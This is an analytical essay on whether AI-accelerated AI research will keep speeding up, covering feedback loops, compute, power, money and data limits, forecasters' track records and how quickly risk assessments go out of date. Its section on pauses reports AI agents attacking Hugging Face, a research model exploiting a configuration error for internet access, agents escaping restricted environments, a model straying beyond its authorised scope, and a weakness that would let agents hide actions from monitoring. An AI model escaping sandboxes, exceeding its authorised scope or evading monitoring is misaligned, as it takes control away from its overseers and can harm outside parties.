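METR's November findings are consistent with this conclusion, because a loop can double the pace of progress without being self-sustaining. Suppose the loop has a strength of 0.5, meaning that each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain half as large. The total effect is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so if staff and compute keep growing as before, algorithmic progress eventually settles at twice its old pace. At 9% per point, against a threshold of 15%, the strength is 0.6 and the pace settles at 2.5 times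 the old one. The pace keeps rising without growth in the other inputs only if the strength is 1 or more.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Zvi writes that such an extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Both forecasts hold only if the feedback loop keeps getting stronger or is already strong enough. METR measured how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, but that is not enough to determine whether either condition is met.

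The staff polls, in which the average reported gain doubled from about 6-fold to 12-fold, allow a crude check of whether the loop is above the 15% threshold. If the two results were three to four months apart, Anthropic's models gained roughly 7 to 10 points on its internal index in that time, assuming the recent rate. Taken at face value, the doubling is then a productivity gain of 7 to 10% per point, which is below the threshold if the points are comparable to those of the ECI. The gain would be lower still after allowing for experiment compute, which the polls don't account for.

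METR did not find a bottleneck for the next 12 months, which makes further acceleration more plausible, but an acceleration can end because AI helps with only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose that two steps in training a model each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement in that step cuts the total from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold reduction. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. A company could easily mistake the first improvement, while it is happening, for the start of an explosion.

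The loop could also become self-sustaining for only some abilities. To speed up its own development, AI mainly has to be good at improving algorithms, a task whose results a computer can often check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for such narrow abilities than for the broad abilities that most of the economy needs.

All of these thresholds assume that the supply of chips doesn't respond to progress. But better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute and data. With this second loop, progress could become self-sustaining even if better software alone would not be enough. This loop would be slower, because companies have to raise money and build data centres before they can use the additional compute.

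## Limits of compute, power, data and money

Much of the money invested in AI already goes into chips and data centres. Sceptics of acceleration argue that recent progress has depended on inputs that grow several-fold a year, which no input can do for long. They expect progress to slow once the supply of chips, electricity, data or money grows more slowly, even if research stays as productive as it is now.

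### How fast the inputs are growing

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.49 times as much performance as a year earlier. The product of these two rates is 5.2, so higher spending explains about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and better chips explain the rest. The trend is less certain for the newest models, because developers publish little about them. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

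The supply of chips is growing more slowly than that. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Some of the largest figures are for plans, so the table separates them from estimates of what already exists. It gives computing power in H100 equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. The figures for electrical power come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, and those for capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta come from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*.

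| Quantity | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 1.5 million H100 equivalents | Estimate for November 2026 |
| Computing power of Meta's Hyperion site | 3.7 million H100 equivalents | Planned for January 2028 |
| Electrical power of the largest data centre | 1,037 megawatts | Estimate for November 2026 |
| Electrical power of Microsoft's Wisconsin site | 2,263 megawatts | Planned for 2028 |
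| Four companies' capital spending, January to September 2026 | Over $515 billion | Spent |
| Their capital spending for all of 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts |

Even estimates of existing sites are approximate. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company documents, and expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its ranking lists the Colossus 2 site in Memphis at 946 megawatts, but its page on its data-centre database gives 1,246 megawatts, which would make Colossus 2 the largest.

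Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Companies' plans imply a slower pace, with the record rising from 1.5 million H100 equivalents in November 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, a doubling about every eleven months. Companies have little time to beat this with a new site, because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. They could still expand existing sites faster than planned, or spread one training run over several sites.

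### Gains that developers can make only once

An input can grow much faster than the total budget while it is a small part of that budget. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the best-known case. Suppose a developer's total training compute grows fivefold a year, while RL starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold a year.

| Year | Total compute | RL compute | RL's share | Everything else | Growth of everything else |
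|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 99 | |
| 1 | 500 | 10 | 2% | 490 | 4.9 times |
| 2 | 2,500 | 100 | 4% | 2,400 | 4.9 times |
| 3 | 12,500 | 1,000 | 8% | 11,500 | 4.8 times |
| 4 | 62,500 | 10,000 | 16% | 52,500 | 4.6 times |
| 5 | 312,500 | 100,000 | 32% | 212,500 | 4.0 times |
| 6 | 1,562,500 | 1,000,000 | 64% | 562,500 | 2.6 times |
| 7 | 7,812,500 | 10,000,000 | 128% | Impossible | |

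For the first few years, the extra RL takes almost no compute from the rest of training. By year 7, RL would need more than the whole training compute budget. From then on, RL compute can grow no faster than the total, which grows fivefold a year. If every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount to a model's score, RL's yearly contribution then falls by 30%, because a fivefold increase is only 0.7 of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale.

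Real developers seem to have used up this room much faster. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, infers from OpenAI's charts that RL compute rose about tenfold from o1 to o3 and tenfold again from o3 to GPT-5. The first version of o1 came out eleven months before GPT-5, so RL compute grew roughly a hundredfold in a year. At that rate, RL would go from 1% of the budget to 20% in one year and exceed the whole budget after about 18 months. Its yearly contribution would then fall by 65%, from 2 orders of magnitude to 0.7.

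The leading companies' share of the world's AI chips also can't keep growing indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If the two companies start at 20% and keep growing at OpenAI's rate, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's.

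Growth in the use of coding agents may reach such a limit sooner. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, an activity that takes 1% of a company's compute would take all of it within seven months. Part of AI's recent help with research could therefore come from a shift of resources that can't continue for long at anything near this pace.

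### Ord's case for slowing, and the cost of inference

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that RL has been worthwhile mainly because it started at such a small scale. He compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. In one, a hundredfold increase in inference compute, the computation the model performs while answering, raises its score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, a hundredfold increase in RL training compute raises the score only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is half as steep, so raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

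The early increases in RL still added little to total training compute. If o1's RL brought the total to 1.01 times the pre-training compute and o3's brought it to 1.1 times, a tenfold increase in RL raised the total by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pre-training compute, or 5.5-fold. Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would cost about a million times as much.

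He concludes that most further gains from reasoning models will have to come from longer reasoning. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, inference costs money every time someone uses the model. In one of his examples, the reasoning model needs about 30 times as many tokens to achieve most of its improvement.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord thought RL could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training and perhaps tenfold again after that. He therefore tentatively expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", though he said new ideas for using compute could change this.

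Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to get a better answer, but disputes how much the cost of that reasoning will hold back progress. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Because the newer model's tokens cost more, the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that cost $50,000 when a model first managed it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

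Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because it comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. In a separate comparison of two RL methods at much smaller scales, the better one improved more than twice as steeply as the other. If better methods also doubled the slope of OpenAI's RL line, a hundredfold increase in RL compute would achieve as much as the same increase in inference compute.

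Falling costs address only part of Ord's argument. They make last year's abilities affordable, but the newest abilities are expensive at first, and a company that wants to keep advancing has to pay that high initial price each time. Cheap distilled models may do better on benchmarks than on other work, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so the measured savings may be larger than the real ones.

The economics of using AI for a task depend on its price relative to the task's value. Redwood Research finds that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have got longer. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore separates the cost of doing more work from the cost of reasoning longer about the same work. A two-day task should cost more than a two-hour one,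 whoever does it. If a model needed two attempts on average, at 3% each, it would cost 6% of what a person would, excluding the cost of checking the result. Inference costs could rise several-fold from there without making AI too expensive for such tasks.

The data from 2026 don't yet show the slowdown, though Ord's main prediction is for 2027 and later. METR found that progress in Anthropic's models sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against a simple link between compute and the pace of progress. But training compute was still growing, so the finding can't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

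### Whether the money can keep growing

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish market report, puts their capital spending for the first nine months at $496.7 billion and their cash from operations at $498 billion, which left them almost nothing, compared with $144.3 billion a year earlier. (Fitzgerald's higher total probably includes leased equipment.) Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

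Companies can borrow when their cash runs short. The same four and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in those nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The article also cites a Bank of America estimate that large cloud companies' capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash available to pay for it. That would be around 1.6 times this year's spending, if both totals cover similar companies. With chips that give 1.49 times the performance per dollar, they would buy about 2.4 times as much computing power. Spending on this scale would sustain the present growth in chip sales, but not fourfold or fivefold growth.

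The strongest argument for continued investment is revenue growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, and that Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the following quarter. If revenue keeps growing at similar rates, lenders have good reason to finance more data centres.

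Even so, once the leading companies use most of the world's AI compute, they can quadruple their own each year only if the world's total nearly quadruples too. At the present rate of improvement in chips, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029. The 2029 figure is roughly 6 to 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, it expects the growth of frontier compute to slow within a few years. It does not expect a sudden stop, because constant spending would still add chips every year and researchers could still find better methods.

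### Memory, electricity, data and time

**Memory chips.** An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside its processor, in the same package. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that HBM and advanced packaging, not processors, were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Agents need especially large amounts of memory because they work with long inputs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts a shortage for such work soon if current trends continue. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had already risen about 30% by May 2026.

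Developers can get around part of the memory shortage with models that need less memory. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open ones. Manufacturers are also expanding. The total computing power of the Google-designed AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly because the newer chips are more powerful. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The shortage therefore seems more likely to make AI expensive to use than to stop progress at the frontier.

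**Electricity.** Power is hard to add quickly because it requires generators, grid connections and buildings. OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, and the company expects at least 10 by the end of 2027. If it reached 12, its capacity would have grown 2.5-fold a year, slower than before but still very fast. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. The delay is good evidence that construction is falling behind demand, though late chips or buildings could have caused it as easily as a lack of power.

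Some companies avoid waiting for the grid by generating their own electricity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* says that to power its Memphis site quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval sooner there. This works for a single site, but the company still has to obtain turbines, fuel and permits. More efficient chips also help. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year while its electrical capacity tripled.

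**Training data.** Pre-training relies largely on a limited stock of usable public text. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI projection that developers will exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032. Developers usually try to get around this limit by selecting text better, generating text with models, and using RL, which trains models on tasks instead of text. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where AI models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel.

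These environments are an inefficient substitute for text. Developers have to build them skill by skill, and they work best where a program can check the result. Ord estimates that a model also receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation from RL as from predicting text. A shortage of text would therefore probably slow progress less in programming and mathematics than in work that is hard to grade.

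**Time.** Training runs have grown about 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that they will reach a full year around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. Runs longer than a year are unlikely, since a developer could often do better by waiting for new chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but this would require more money and power.

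Experiments also take time, and adding researchers can't cut a three-month training run to one month. Companies mostly get around this by running many smaller experiments in parallel, but these can miss improvements that help only at large scale. METR's finding of no bottleneck at Anthropic covers only the next 12 months, and several of the limits above would start to slow progress later than that.

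### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI also slowed down on purpose. On 18 August 2026 it announced a pause in some of its frontier training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that the unreleased Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety work. The pause in RL training for products lasted two weeks, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned RL run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

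The next pause in training began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days.

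OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the public waited only weeks longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

The two-week and 11-day pauses together stopped the affected training for at most 25 days. If time horizons double every four months, a 25-day halt to all progress would leave them about 13% shorter than they would otherwise have been. The actual loss was probably smaller because the pauses covered only part of OpenAI's work, though the delay to its largest RL run could have increased the loss. Other companies could keep training during the pauses.

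These pauses have ended, but their causes could recur. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. A longer pause could slow progress considerably, even if chips and money were plentiful.

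## What forecasters expected and what happened

If well-informed people have regularly underestimated AI progress, their current estimates are probably too low as well. Many forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can now be compared with outcomes. The errors go in both directions, and their size depends on who made the forecast and what it was about.

### Forecasts that were too low

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests). The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks. The Olympiad result alone would not show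 that the forecasts were bad, since unlikely events sometimes happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing. That matched the forecast for 2030, but a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one.

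The panel was also too cautious about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

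The experts' figure almost exactly matches the old trend. Starting from 1.5 hours at the beginning of the survey, doubling every seven months gives about 3.4 hours by the end of December, while doubling every four months gives about 6.4. Whether or not the experts did this calculation, their forecast did not reflect the faster pace since 2024.

Ajeya Cotra did allow for some acceleration. On 14 January 2026 she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she called her forecast "much too conservative" in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66. But Opus 4.6 had succeeded at least once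 on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and ten months remained. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. Like Todd, she thought that models able to do weeks of work might soon manage far longer projects. She reasoned that people can usually divide such projects into smaller pieces.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has a reported horizon of about a working week, which matches the top of her original range. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would be around 85 hours by the end of December. That is 3.5 times her January forecast but below her revised one.

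Forecasts like these can look more biased than they are because people check them early. A prediction of the highest score by December can prove too low in May, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year ends. Any review halfway through the year will therefore find mostly underestimates.

### A survey with a full year of results

A survey by the AI Digest avoids this problem because all its questions were about 2025, which has ended. Its 421 participants were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

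| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
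| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters' benchmark predictions were close for mathematics and machine-learning research, too low for hacking and too high for software repairs. They did not, then, generally underestimate progress on benchmarks. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

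The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey gave them an old starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many of them expected revenue to triple at most, which would have produced $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. Revenue actually rose 4.8-fold. They also greatly overestimated public concern, so enthusiasm about AI didn't bias all their answers in the same direction.

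They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. That outcome alone doesn't prove they made a mistake, because events with a 30% probability should happen almost a third of the time. But the written explanations show that many forecasters thought about whether AI could invent new weapons and paid too little attention to the help it could give people without expertise.

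### Forecasts of faster research

METR's November assessment also surprised people who professionally study AI's effect on research. They included Greenblatt, who had forecast 1.15 to 1.3, and the AI Futures Project, which in 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

In August 2026 the project updated a model that simulates many possible futures. Even under Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derive a factor of 1.7 from METR's report by counting only the part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. They estimate that this puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure.

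The size of the error in these forecasts is uncertain because it depends on METR's central estimate, which is much less certain than a benchmark score. At the low end of METR's range, the overall acceleration would be a factor of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its own effect would be a factor of 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range.

### Forecasts that were too high

Until November, AI progress seemed slower than *AI 2027* had predicted. In February, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, a development predicted for 24 months after the scenario's publication would take about 37 months. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was about $20 billion, slightly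 above the predicted $18 billion.

The graders got 65% by averaging over categories such as compute and revenue. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of those were about compute. Time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the project's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of a curve the project had published with an error in it.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean progress had sped up, because the graders had also dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. At that point, AI's contribution to research was much further behind schedule than most other measures, partly because the graders had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Less than three months later,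 METR's report put a closely related measure ahead of schedule.

A scenario's dates can differ from its authors' forecasts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the dates in *AI 2027* were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for AI that programs better than the best people was 2030, while the scenario has it in March 2027. Progress could therefore be slower than in *AI 2027* and still faster than Lifland expected.

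Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also moved their median date for "weakly general AI" later between 2025 and July 2026, when it was August 2028. This is weak evidence that progress disappointed them, because anyone who thinks an event could happen at any moment has to move the expected date later as time passes without it. Metaculus also defines the event through specific tests, so a model can improve greatly without meeting every condition.

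Predictions of particular events often fail too, even when forecasters seem to have a good sense of the general direction. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by an investor, makes about ten predictions for the next year and grades them itself. Of 69 predictions with published results, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed.

### Why general AI can still look decades away

The experts who underestimated the programming scores are from a panel whose median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition of AGI partly explains that date. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and at no more than five times the cost. A model could automate most programming and still not meet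 this definition because it fell short in one occupation.

The 2050 date also assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Experts first estimated the probability of this, with a median of 80%. Multiplying the median answers gives a rough unconditional forecast.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
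| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The year in which AGI becomes more likely than not is therefore closer to 2057 than to 2050. Because the date depends on when the panelists agree, a dispute over the definition could delay it even after a suitable system exists.

Forecasters disagree more deeply about what test scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Someone who shares Erdil's view can predict fast gains on every benchmark and still expect AGI late, because they doubt that the gains will carry over to ordinary work. They therefore have little reason to change their date when a model sets a new record, and would have more if there were evidence of models doing whole jobs.

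The panel's forecasts for a single benchmark also imply a sharp slowdown, so doubts about benchmarks can't explain all of its caution. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. Even if the horizon reached eight hours at the start of 2030, its doubling time would be about two and a half years. The superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028. The panel gave its 2026 and 2030 forecasts in answer to separate questions, so few members may have noticed what they imply together.

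A median also hides large differences. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters on the panel raised their estimate of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and experts raised theirs by 0.20. The latest forecasts of when AGI will arrive also predate METR's November findings.

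### How to correct for past errors

The simplest correction is to add the average past error to the next forecast. In the AI Digest survey, results on the four benchmarks scored in percent averaged 6.6 points above the forecast, so a new forecast of 60% would become 66.6%. But the four errors varied so widely, from −7 to +20 points, that the average has a standard error of about 6 points, and the true bias could easily be zero.

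A forecaster can allow for this by applying only part of the correction:

correction = average past error × τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the average, and τ is the size of lasting bias the forecaster would have considered normal before seeing the record. If both are 6 points, the correction is half the average error, and the forecast rises from 60% to about 63%. If 16 forecasts had the same average error and scatter, s would fall to 3 points and the correction would be about 5 points. This assumes the errors are independent, but one unexpectedly good model can raise every score in the same year. The forecast also needs a wide range, because individual errors varied by about 12 points around their average.

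When forecasters can identify the cause of an error, it is better to correct that cause. The panel's time-horizon forecast was too low because it matched a doubling time of seven months. A forecaster could switch to four months and return to seven if new measurements showed a slowdown. It also helps to state in advance which evidence would change a forecast. Redwood Research did this in April, when it doubted that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive but said it would radically shorten its timelines if it believed the claim.

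The AI Futures Project has now made a much larger correction. During 2025 its forecasters had moved their dates later. In early 2026 Kokotajlo brought forward his median for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the dates hardly changed. On 10 November, after METR's report, the project's forecasters all said that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

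One of their methods keeps only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and gives a median of February 2027. But such a speed-up was very unlikely under the model, so this forecast relies on unusual simulations. If the model lacks some important cause, those simulations may match METR's figure for the wrong reason. Requiring them also to match a smaller speed-up in May gives a later date. Simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several use the same data from Anthropic, so they aren't independent confirmation. Lifland and colleagues could not reach a firm conclusion about why their model had failed.

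Lifland's own record is a reason not to assume that a bias will last. The project's 2025 model gave December 2028 for AI that outperforms the best programmers, and he moved his forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown errors in the model. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, and planned to adjust the new model's forecast in a similar way, but by less. By November he expected AI to replace even the researchers in 2027. If he is right this time, the 2025 model's original date was closer than his adjusted one.

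## How quickly risk assessments go out of date

People keep relying on a risk assessment while developers replace the models it covers, so every assessment contains a forecast even if its authors don't state one. How long an assessment stays valid depends on how far the assessed models were from a dangerous level of capability and how fast newer models are approaching that level.

Suppose a dangerous project would take a skilled person 40 hours, and the best model can handle tasks of up to 10 hours. The model is then safe by a margin of m = 4. If task length doubles every T months, the assessment lasts

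T × log2(m) months

A fourfold safety margin lasts for two doublings of the length of tasks AI can complete, which takes 14 months if that length doubles every seven months and 8 months if it doubles every four. Widening the margin from fourfold to eightfold adds one doubling time, while doubling the pace of progress halves the time any margin lasts. When the UK AI Security Institute revised its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks from 8 months to 4.7, the expected life of a fourfold margin fell from 16 months to 9.4.

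The pace of progress can also change after the assessment. If an assessor expects an assessment to stay current for 14 months, but progress becomes twice as fast after four, the remaining ten months' worth of progress takes only five months. The assessment then goes out of date after nine months, and a review planned for month 12 comes three months late.

The margin depends on how reliable a model has to be before it is dangerous. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 12 hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 70 minutes. Its margin for the 40-hour project is therefore a factor of 3.3 at 50% reliability and 34 at 80%. If the length of task it can do doubles every four months, the assessment stays valid for 7 months at 50% reliability and 20 months at 80%. An attacker who can easily try again doesn't need 80% reliability, so it is safer to assume the shorter period.

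The calculation treats a model's ability as fixed once its training ends, but it can rise afterwards as users find better prompts and developers connect the model to new tools. OpenAI tripled one model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings. If a new tool makes a model 1.5 times as capable the day after an assessment, a fourfold margin shrinks to 2.7-fold and lasts 5.7 months instead of 8.

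Safeguards can also fail while a model's capabilities stay the same. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, notes that Anthropic then revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons to a less favourable one. Testing the models' abilities more often would not have found this gap. If defences improve, an assessment stays accurate for longer than the formula implies.

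### Early updates and late reviews

The International AI Safety Report, an annual review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, first appeared in January 2025, and an update followed by October. In an article listed in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, Bengio, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl explained that AI's rapid progress had made the update necessary, writing in their headline that AI was advancing far faster than an annual report could track. Over nine months, an ability that doubles every seven months grows 2.4-fold, while one that doubles every four months grows 4.8-fold. A risk assessment that allowed for fourfold growth would have held until the update at the slower rate but not at the faster one.

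The information in companies' own reports is also several months old by the time outsiders have reviewed it. Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August 2026, but the report covered events only up to 15 July. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. METR's review of the section on automated research came out on 5 November, almost four months after the coverage date. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would have grown 1.9-fold in that time.

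New evidence can make an assessment out of date even if the models have barely changed. In mid-August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues report that about twelve weeks later he had moved his forecast to 2027 because of METR's findings. The faster progress was already under way in August.

### Tests that no longer rule out a danger

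Many assessments test models on tasks that are easier than the dangerous ones. If a model can't solve short research problems, it almost certainly can't run a laboratory's research. This reasoning works only while the model fails. A model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, but the test can no longer show that it is safe or how far it is from being dangerous.

Anthropic has reached this point with its tests of AI research. In August it still rated the risk from automated research as "low" but, according to the same commentary, with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. *wunan's shortform* quotes a critic of one of the company's system cards, who said that all of the company's tests of AI research were close to saturation and that heavy users reported a median twofold gain in productivity. The critic concluded that the tests provided very little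 evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration.

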